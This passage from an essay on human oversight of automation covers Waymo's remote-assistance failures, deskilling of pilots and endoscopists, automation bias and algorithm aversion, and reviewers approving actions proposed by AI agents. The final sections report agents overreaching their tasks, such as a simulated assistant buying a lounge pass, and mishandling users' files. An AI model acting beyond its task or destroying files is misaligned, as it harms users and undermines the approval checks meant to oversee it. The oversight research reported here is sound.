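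Waymo had already recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 over a fault that could make them pass a stopped school bus after first slowing or stopping. The company said every affected car had the corrected software by November, so the Austin car should have had it. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). It is not public how many of these involved an agent's answer.

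The NTSB was still investigating the cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026. A spokesperson had said the final report would take 12 to 24 months, according to Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses*. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the board has since looked into another Austin case, from 25 March. On 9 November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had come after the software fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

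### The San Francisco blackout

Before the Austin case, Waymo had already had trouble keeping up with its cars' requests for advice. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, which hit nearly a third of the city, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sometimes sent requests for an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the blackout caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog.

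Waymo gave city supervisors more detail in March 2026. In the early stages the cars mostly continued their trips, but by evening the growing number of requests was overloading the system. Answers took longer than usual, and some cars waited for them at intersections, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo eventually paused its service and directed the fleet to pull over and park.

The 7,000 crossings are not enough to calculate a failure rate. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo did not give California's Public Utilities Commission a count of the stalled cars. The company acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles.

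The surge that left cars stuck also made it harder for the people trying to move them to reach Waymo. It delayed answers on the telephone line that Waymo keeps for police and firefighters, according to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the line 31 times and that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case.

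Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that companies may be bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle. Some Waymos were blocking other Waymos, so agents might have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

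Smith also considered whether the cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested. Waymo's later explanation points to the backlog instead. Still, software that readily rejects advice is more likely to stay stuck at a dark junction when the advice is right, though it is less likely to follow wrong advice past a school bus.

### Why one cause can swamp a well-staffed office

Remote assistance is cheap because many cars share a few agents. This works as long as the cars need help at different times. If one event makes hundreds of them need help at once, even an office that usually has plenty of spare capacity can fall behind quickly.

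This example uses Waymo's figures of 70 agents and 3,000 cars, but the other numbers are invented. Each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so the agents can handle 70 × 2 = 140 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, which makes 3,000 / 60 = 50 a minute. About 25 agents are busy at any time and 45 are free.

Now a power cut affects 800 of the cars. Each of these reaches another dark junction, and sends another request, 4 minutes after its last answer. The other 2,200 cars still send a request an hour after their last answer. If every request took only the usual 30 seconds, or 0.5 minutes, the number of requests per minute would be

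800 / 4.5 + 2,200 / 60.5 ≈ 178 + 36 = 214

This is well above 140, so a queue forms. It does not grow for ever, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not reach the next junction. Let T be the number of minutes from a request to its answer. The queue stops growing when the cars send exactly as many requests as the agents can handle:

800 / (4 + T) + 2,200 / (60 + T) = 140

The solution is T ≈ 3.6 minutes. To check, 800 / 7.6 is about 105 and 2,200 / 63.6 is about 35, which add up to 140. Every request now takes about seven times as long as normal. At any moment, about 140 × 3.6 ≈ 500 cars are waiting for an answer. About 125 of them are among the 2,200 cars that the power cut did not affect, which also have to wait because all the cars share the same agents.

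With 107 agents instead of 70, the office could just about keep up. Alternatively, if the 800 cars sent a request every 8 minutes instead of every 4, total demand would drop to about 130 a minute and the queue would almost disappear.

The real blackout was probably more complicated. A car stopped at a junction blocks traffic, which creates unusual situations for the cars behind it and may lead to more requests. Agents can also answer only the types of request Waymo has certified them for, so fewer than 70 may have been available to answer requests about dark traffic signals.

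Smith argues that if a car waiting for advice stops in an active lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably better described as Level 3 than Level 4. The case for remote assistance depends on the car being able to wait safely, and a car stopped in the middle of an intersection is not waiting safely.

### Sending fewer requests

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests. It said it had introduced them out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. It began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively".

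The deferral rule supports this. A request has a cost, c, which includes the delay, and in a blackout each request also delays the others in the queue. When c rises, a car should go ahead alone in some cases where it would otherwise have checked. If agents nearly always confirmed the software's plan, dropping the requests would reduce safety only slightly. Waymo presumably has the records to work this out, but has not published how often agents overruled the cars.

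Waymo gives up having a person look at the junction. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, so a junction with dark signals was more likely than usual to have an officer in it. A car that proceeds more decisively because it has information about a power cut could treat such a junction as an ordinary four-way stop. Waymo's November 2026 recall over manual traffic control suggests this is a weakness, although the collision behind that recall had nothing to do with the blackout. It would be safer to drop the human check at empty junctions and keep it wherever the sensors detect a person in the road.

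A company can also add staff or take cars off the road. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will activate more of them, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available if necessary. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo told the supervisors it had hired extra people for surges, but its representative could not say how many. Sending fewer requests has the advantage of working from the first minute of an outage, before anyone has called in more staff.

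### Rules adopted in 2026

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, summarised in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Remote drivers and assistants must meet licensing and training standards. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, a limit that the 53-minute wait would have broken. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone electronically, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments wanted something similar in March, but Waymo's representative would not commit to it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

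The DMV's summary mentions no minimum number of agents per car, maximum latency or deadline for answering a car's request. The two-minute rule may still give companies some reason to employ more agents. In the invented example, a car waits 3.6 minutes for an answer, so if it needed advice before it could move, it would still be inside the zone after the company had directed it to leave. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised, so the state should get the kind of count that Waymo did not provide after the blackout.

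At the federal level, Markey asked NHTSA in March to investigate how companies use remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced that he was preparing a bill with standards for latency, staff location and qualifications, and reporting. The industry has had a voluntary code, written by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, since 2023. Waymo says that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the code. According to Waymo, the audit covered training, daily operations and whether the agents' work really counted as assistance, but the company does not mention any test of how its staff would cope with a surge of requests.

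## Whether people can cope with what the machine cannot

The remote agent in Austin gave the wrong answer to a fairly simple question about a school bus. People who rely on human oversight usually expect a person to cope with something harder, a situation nobody prepared for.

### How experts deal with the unfamiliar

In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described three levels at which people control a complex system. At the skill level they act with little conscious thought, as a driver does when staying in a lane. At the rule level they recognise a situation and apply a rule they already have. For example, a pilot who gets an engine fire warning starts the fire checklist. At the knowledge level no rule fits, so they have to reason from their understanding of how the system works, predict what a plan would do, and try it. This is slow and tiring, and it goes wrong if their understanding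 is wrong.

A situation that a machine has no model of can still be routine for a person. Human drivers have a rule for a police officer who waves them through a red light. Hogan had no rule for his first traffic break, so he was closer to the knowledge level. Part of the human advantage is therefore just a larger stock of rules, which designers can copy once they know about them. If a situation is new to everyone, people have to reason their way through it.

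In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about hard decisions. Most said they had not compared options. They recognised what kind of fire it was, thought of a response that usually worked, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan or thought of another. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. It is quick because the commander accepts the first plan that seems workable instead of looking for the best one.

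In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was in a basement he did not know about. He had seen enough kitchen fires to know that this one was behaving strangely, though he had not worked out why. Klein's evidence is largely people's own accounts after the event, which may make their thinking look tidier than it was.

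Experience can also mislead. In January 1989 the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 began to fail, and smoke reached the cockpit. The crew shut down the right engine, partly because the captain suspected it based on his understanding of the air conditioning, which was wrong for this model. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England, and 47 people died.

### United 232 and Qantas 32

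On 19 July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart at 37,000 feet. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The manual had no procedure for this, and the airline's maintenance staff could not offer one over the radio.

The crew found they could still partly control the aircraft with the two wing engines. More thrust on one side turned it towards the other, and more on both sides raised the nose. A DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger came forward and worked the throttles while the three crew members handled the radio, the checklists and the approach. The aircraft responded late to every change and kept pitching slowly up and down. It reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, about 44 minutes after the engine failed, but it was descending too fast and broke up on landing.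 Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. The NTSB later had DC-10 pilots try the same thing in a simulator, and concluded that nobody could usefully train for such a landing and that the crew had done far better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

On 4 November 2010 an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulics. The aircraft's monitoring system displayed dozens of fault messages, many with a checklist attached, and the crew circled for about 50 minutes while they worked through them. They did not follow the instructions to move fuel between tanks when messages warned of an imbalance, because fuel was leaking. They also tested how the aircraft handled before committing to a landing. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigated, reported that all 469 people on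 board were unhurt.

Hollnagel and Dekker argue that departing from procedure can be safer than following it in a non-standard situation. The decision about the fuel is a good example, but the crew had to know enough about the fuel system to judge which instruction no longer made sense.

Both crews had advantages that most people who supervise automation lack. They knew their aircraft well and stayed in the air long enough to experiment. The DC-10 had four experienced pilots in the cockpit and the A380 had five, so some could think while others flew. A safety driver alone in a test car has a few seconds to act, and a remote agent answering a robotaxi's query has usually only just begun to look at the scene they must judge.

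We cannot work out a success rate from cases like these, because people tend to retell the remarkable rescues. In 1985 the crew of a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 also lost all their hydraulics and tried to steer with the engines. They kept the aircraft flying for about half an hour before it hit a mountain, killing 520 people. In 2003 the crew of a cargo Airbus hit by a missile over Baghdad steered the same way and landed safely. The 747 had also lost most of its tail fin, so the different outcomes may be due more to the damage than to the pilots. To estimate how often people cope, we would need a record of every flight on which something unforeseen happened, including those where the crew fixed the problem and nobody wrote a report.

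Once engineers know that something people improvised is needed, they can sometimes build a machine to do it. In 1995 NASA landed an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10, with a computer steering it by engine thrust alone. The people in the DC-10 had the advantage of being able to attempt this kind of steering the first time it was needed.

### How automation may erode skill

Bainbridge described two ways in which operators lose the abilities they need in an emergency. The first is that manual skill decays, especially the judgement of how much to adjust a control and when. An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After years of monitoring, a formerly skilled operator may overshoot too. During a fault, the operator then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

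The second concerns knowledge. People can devise a new strategy only if they understand the process, and Bainbridge argued that this understanding develops through using it and getting feedback on the results. People recall knowledge less easily if they seldom use it. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

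In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested both kinds of ability in 16 airline pilots who averaged 17,844 flying hours. They flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation, beside a copilot who carried out orders but gave no advice.

The 16 pilots' hand flying was mostly sound, with few serious deviations, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Recent practice was not significantly linked to performance on arrival and approach.

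Navigating without the flight computer went much worse. The pilots could still tune and follow a radio beacon, but many lost track of where they were or what they had to do next. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot made no error of this kind.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, with the usual warnings switched off. The pilots almost always noticed that something was odd, but only nine of the 16 diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. In the third fault, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, similar to what happened on Air France 447. Fifteen pilots diagnosed it, but 15 also came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of the group did so at least four times.

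These results fit Bainbridge's point about knowledge better than her point about manual skill. However, Casner and colleagues recorded an altitude or speed error only when a pilot strayed by more than 300 feet or 10 knots, so they could have missed the loss of fine timing she described. Automation is a plausible cause of the weaknesses, but the study cannot establish that because it had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation and no earlier scores for the same pilots.

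Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight set off the stall warning more often, with a correlation of 0.76. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight when automation is on let their diagnostic skills fade. Alternatively, some pilots may just have been less absorbed in the simulation that day.

### Doctors who use AI to find growths in the bowel

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Several companies sell software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, so researchers can compare how well doctors do with and without it.

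Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced the AI software, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

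The main difficulty is that other things changed too. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, and doctors find adenomas less often in younger people. But this probably explains little of the fall. The rate was 35.6 per cent in patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent in the rest, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by

6.0 / (35.6 − 14.8) ≈ 0.29

or 29 percentage points, to produce the whole difference. The median age fell only from 62 to 59, and Budzyń and colleagues found much the same effect after adjusting for age and sex.

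Workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The waiting-list patients may also have differed in unrecorded ways. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations and treats the result as an early signal.

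If the fall was real, it might reflect reduced effort more than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully could presumably recover sooner than one who has forgotten what to look for.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows their results beside the Polish ones.

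| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian figures count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma, so only the changes along each row are comparable. Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the software. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is consistent with a modest loss, though probably not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The result for the less experienced doctors is weaker evidence, because they were still learning during the trial and some did fewer than 30 examinations in the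 last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. They suggest that the harm may fade once the software is gone. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) also covered doctors who kept using AI. One centre installed the software in half its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. Some of those doctors were improving over the same period, which could have hidden a small loss. The three studies make a large and general loss of skill look unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller one or one that depends on how a clinic works.

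### People who learn with AI from the start

The doctors and pilots in these studies had learned their work before the automation arrived, or at least before they relied on it heavily. Bainbridge's concern about later generations applies more to people who learn with AI available.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. Engineers who delegated the work tended to lose most, while those who stayed engaged with it kept more of what they had learned. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so the difference between these two groups could also reflect the kind of people in them.

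The experiment in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar pattern in students. Straight after the session, 85 per cent of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48 per cent of those who had used it. In a later test, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall any line. On one task the students without AI also worked for nearly twice as long, which may partly explain why they remembered more.

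People need persistence as well as knowledge, since the first idea often fails in an unfamiliar situation. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems with or without an AI that would give the answer on request. After the AI was removed, those who had used it did worse and persisted less than those who had not.

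Other trials found no harm, or a benefit. Fan cites one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked it to explain concepts. In another trial, with about 1,000 school pupils, an AI tutor that readily gave solutions lowered unaided exam scores by 17 per cent, while a version that gave hints had no detectable effect. Learning therefore seems to depend a good deal on whether the AI leaves people some of the thinking. None of these trials tested people on a real emergency or followed them for the years it takes to become an expert.

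### Training for an event nobody can rehearse

A simulator can reproduce only the faults its programmers thought of. Bainbridge concluded that training for unknown faults should teach general strategies, such as how to solve a problem using the information at hand. She also saw a use for simulating faults known to the trainer but not to the trainee.

Practising familiar emergencies may not be enough. In Casner's study, pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the others on any of the three faults. The study had only 16 pilots and could easily have missed a modest benefit. But Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few failures, so pilots learn those failures but little about diagnosis in general.

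Varying the practice seems to help. In a small simulator experiment published in 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues gave two groups of airline pilots the same amount of training. One group practised problems in a predictable form, the other in varied and unpredictable forms. The second group coped better with a later test that surprised the pilots. The test required principles they had already practised, so it is better evidence for training people to use what they know under surprise than for training them to handle something wholly new.

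Teamwork is another general skill. The captain of United 232 gave much of the credit to crew resource management, which trains pilots to share out work, speak up and use everyone's knowledge. The training helped even though it did not cover the loss of all hydraulics. This is one captain's judgement about one flight, but the way his crew divided the work makes it believable.

Regular manual work is the most direct way to keep a skill, and Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. The manual work has to exercise the right skill. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but in that mode the computer still calculates where to steer and the pilot only follows. Casner and colleagues recommend sometimes flying without the flight director, and practicing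 navigation and diagnosis more often, which could be done on a computer.

Practising the real task without the software can harm other people. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in 39.5 per cent of examinations with AI and 31.9 per cent before it. If that whole difference was due to the software, doctors who switched it off to practise would miss every relevant polyp in about one patient in 13. To avoid this, a hospital could have doctors practise on recorded examinations, or have them search first and consult the software before they finish.

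Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little experience from daily work. This is a problem for an owner who bought the automation partly to save on skilled staff. Hollnagel and Dekker point out that Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737 models needed no extra training to fly the 737 MAX.

### Whether the human advantage is shrinking

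Evidence from roads in 2026 is mixed on whether machines are catching up with people in unfamiliar situations. The Waymo on Interstate 280 mishandled a traffic break that Hogan had understood at first sight, but the one in Austin had correctly stopped for the school bus before a person gave it the wrong advice. Waymo says its cars resolve most of their requests for help themselves, though it is not public how many of the cars' answers were right or how many of the situations were truly new.

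A fair comparison would put people and current systems through the same unfamiliar situations, with the same information and the same time to respond. It would also have to specify which people, because an expert with four colleagues and an hour to think is a very different safeguard from a tired supervisor working alone.

People's advantage over AI could also shrink because their own skills decline, even if the AI does not improve. If programmers who learn with AI understand their code less well, as the 2026 experiments suggest, they will have less knowledge to reason from when the AI makes a mistake it cannot fix.

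## Trusting the machine too much or too little

A person who understands an unfamiliar situation can still make the wrong decision by accepting a machine's bad advice, but ignoring the machine altogether means losing its help in the many cases it handles better than people do. People therefore have to judge how much to rely on it in each case.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See (2004) treat trust as an attitude. Someone who trusts a machine expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the machine's advice or leaving it in control. A person can have one without the other. A nurse who distrusts a monitor may still rely on it because she has no time to check the patient herself, and a pilot who trusts the autopilot may fly by hand to stay in practice.

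Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the machine is in the case at hand. Lee and See call how closely a person's trust follows differences in the machine's ability "resolution". Someone whose trust has poor resolution might trust a translation program equally on a weather report and on a contract, though it translates weather reports much better.

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named the two errors that badly calibrated trust can cause. Misuse is relying on a machine when one should not, and disuse is neglecting a machine that would have helped. Automation bias, a form of misuse, includes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, treats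 it as harder to rely on a system only when it is right than to spot its errors or take over when it fails.

### Why a good record can mislead

Suppose a machine is right in 99 per cent of 10,000 cases. It gets 70 of the 100 unmodelled cases wrong, but only 30 of the other 9,900. The 99 per cent figure is accurate overall, but the machine is wrong in 70 per cent of unmodelled cases.

Users may not learn from experience how the machine performs in cases it was not built for. If 1 per cent of cases are of this kind, a user who has seen 50 random cases has a 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60 per cent chance of never having met one. The user can therefore have good reason to trust the machine in routine work, but wrongly extend that trust to the cases where human judgement matters most.

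Now suppose the user alone would get 90 per cent of routine cases right and 60 per cent of unmodelled ones. Always following the machine gives 9,900 right answers, and never following it gives 8,970. Following it only in routine cases gives 9,930, but the user has to know which cases are routine.

The user does not have to know this perfectly. Overriding the machine in an unmodelled case raises the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points. Overriding it in a routine case lowers the chance by about 9.7 points. If q is the share of overridden cases that are truly unmodelled, overriding helps on average when

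30q > 9.7(1 − q), or q > 0.24

The user's suspicions can be wrong about three times in four and still be worth acting on. But only one case in 100 is unmodelled, so a user who felt vaguely uneasy about every fifth case would be wrong too often. Even if those suspicions caught every unmodelled case, only one in 20 would be right (q = 0.05).

### Following wrong advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people working with and without a computer aid in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), half of the 80 students had the aid and half used only the instruments. The experimenters told everyone that the instruments were 100 per cent reliable, and told those with the aid that it was highly reliable but not infallible.

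When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, they followed the instruction about two-thirds of the time. But Skitka's report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* adds that the aid modestly improved performance on all other events, so removing it would have made performance on those events slightly worse.

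In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) report a similar bias among radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
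|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps probably overstate the harm of bad advice, because correct suggestions may have raised scores above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the figures do not transfer directly to practice, because the system was simulated. A real product would probably make fewer errors, but radiologists might also trust it more.

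AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues in which ten readers examined 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. They also looked at these images slightly less intently with AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, however, they cleared healthy patients more often with AI than without it. This suggests that a missing mark can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because the reader has nothing to question.

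False alarms can mislead beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of those scans as unremarkable when working without the AI, but only 23 per cent when working with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable either way.

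Language models produce the same problem in written cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They diagnosed six invented patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

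### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

People can also abandon a machine too readily. In the first of five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people forecast how well business students had done on their course. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants saw the model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the real results, while others did not. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten more students.

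The model was more accurate, but participants who had seen it perform were much less likely to choose it. Their average confidence in it was about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better than the human forecaster, and even they were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform.

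The same person could show both automation bias and disuse. Dietvorst's participants learned the true result after each practice forecast, and they often saw the model get it wrong because the task was hard. An operator who never learns the outcome of most cases has no such reminders that the machine can be wrong. When that operator notices a serious error, perhaps in an unmodelled case, they may stop using the machine for routine work too. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, that overreaction would mean 930 fewer right answers.

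In the bonus experiment, people had to rely entirely on either their own forecasts or the model's. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Allowing small adjustments could therefore reduce disuse with little harm in routine cases, but such adjustments would not correct an answer that is completely wrong.

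### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base. Both crew members died. The Patriot tracks objects by radar and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery.

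The Patriot crew could check very little. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units had. They had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The British inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

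On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet over Iraq, killing the pilot, after the system classified the jet as a ballistic missile.

A very low error rate could have produced both shootdowns. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and counted 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot deployments. If every flight had come within view of every battery, there would have been 41,000 × 60 ≈ 2.5 million encounters, and an error rate of one in a million would have led to two or three shootdowns. There were actually fewer encounters, so the error rate was probably higher, but a crew could still have seen the system classify aircraft correctly for weeks.

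Blaming the Tornado shootdown only on the crew's trust in a machine would be unfair. Their one independent check seemed to confirm the classification, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. But the British inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. It also found the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles too broad for the threat in Iraq. Telling the crew to be more sceptical would have helped only if they also had some way to tell a false alarm from a real missile, which a working data link could have provided.

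### Approving what software agents do

People who use software agents often have to make similar decisions dozens of times a day, usually with much less at stake. The agent proposes an action, such as deleting a file, and the user approves or rejects it. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

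That figure alone does not show that users are careless. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands. Users do reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents.

Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test, in which it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting real files. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product, in which an automated check now replaces most requests. The check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands but missed the other 116, and users may watch a system even less closely when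 it rarely needs their approval.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), human reviewers did better. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those that went beyond the task. These were probably easier to catch than one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, because the requests described each action in plain language, the session was short and the unwanted actions were common.

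Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, and their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve every action. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that the assistant asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomized, but the result suggests that people who write their own rules may not enforce them.

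Other users stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for example because it showed a short command to run a script but not what the script would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, who found that users often had to choose between burdensome approvals and automated decisions they could not inspect.

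### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined how supervision of Claude Code varied with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, this rose to over 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

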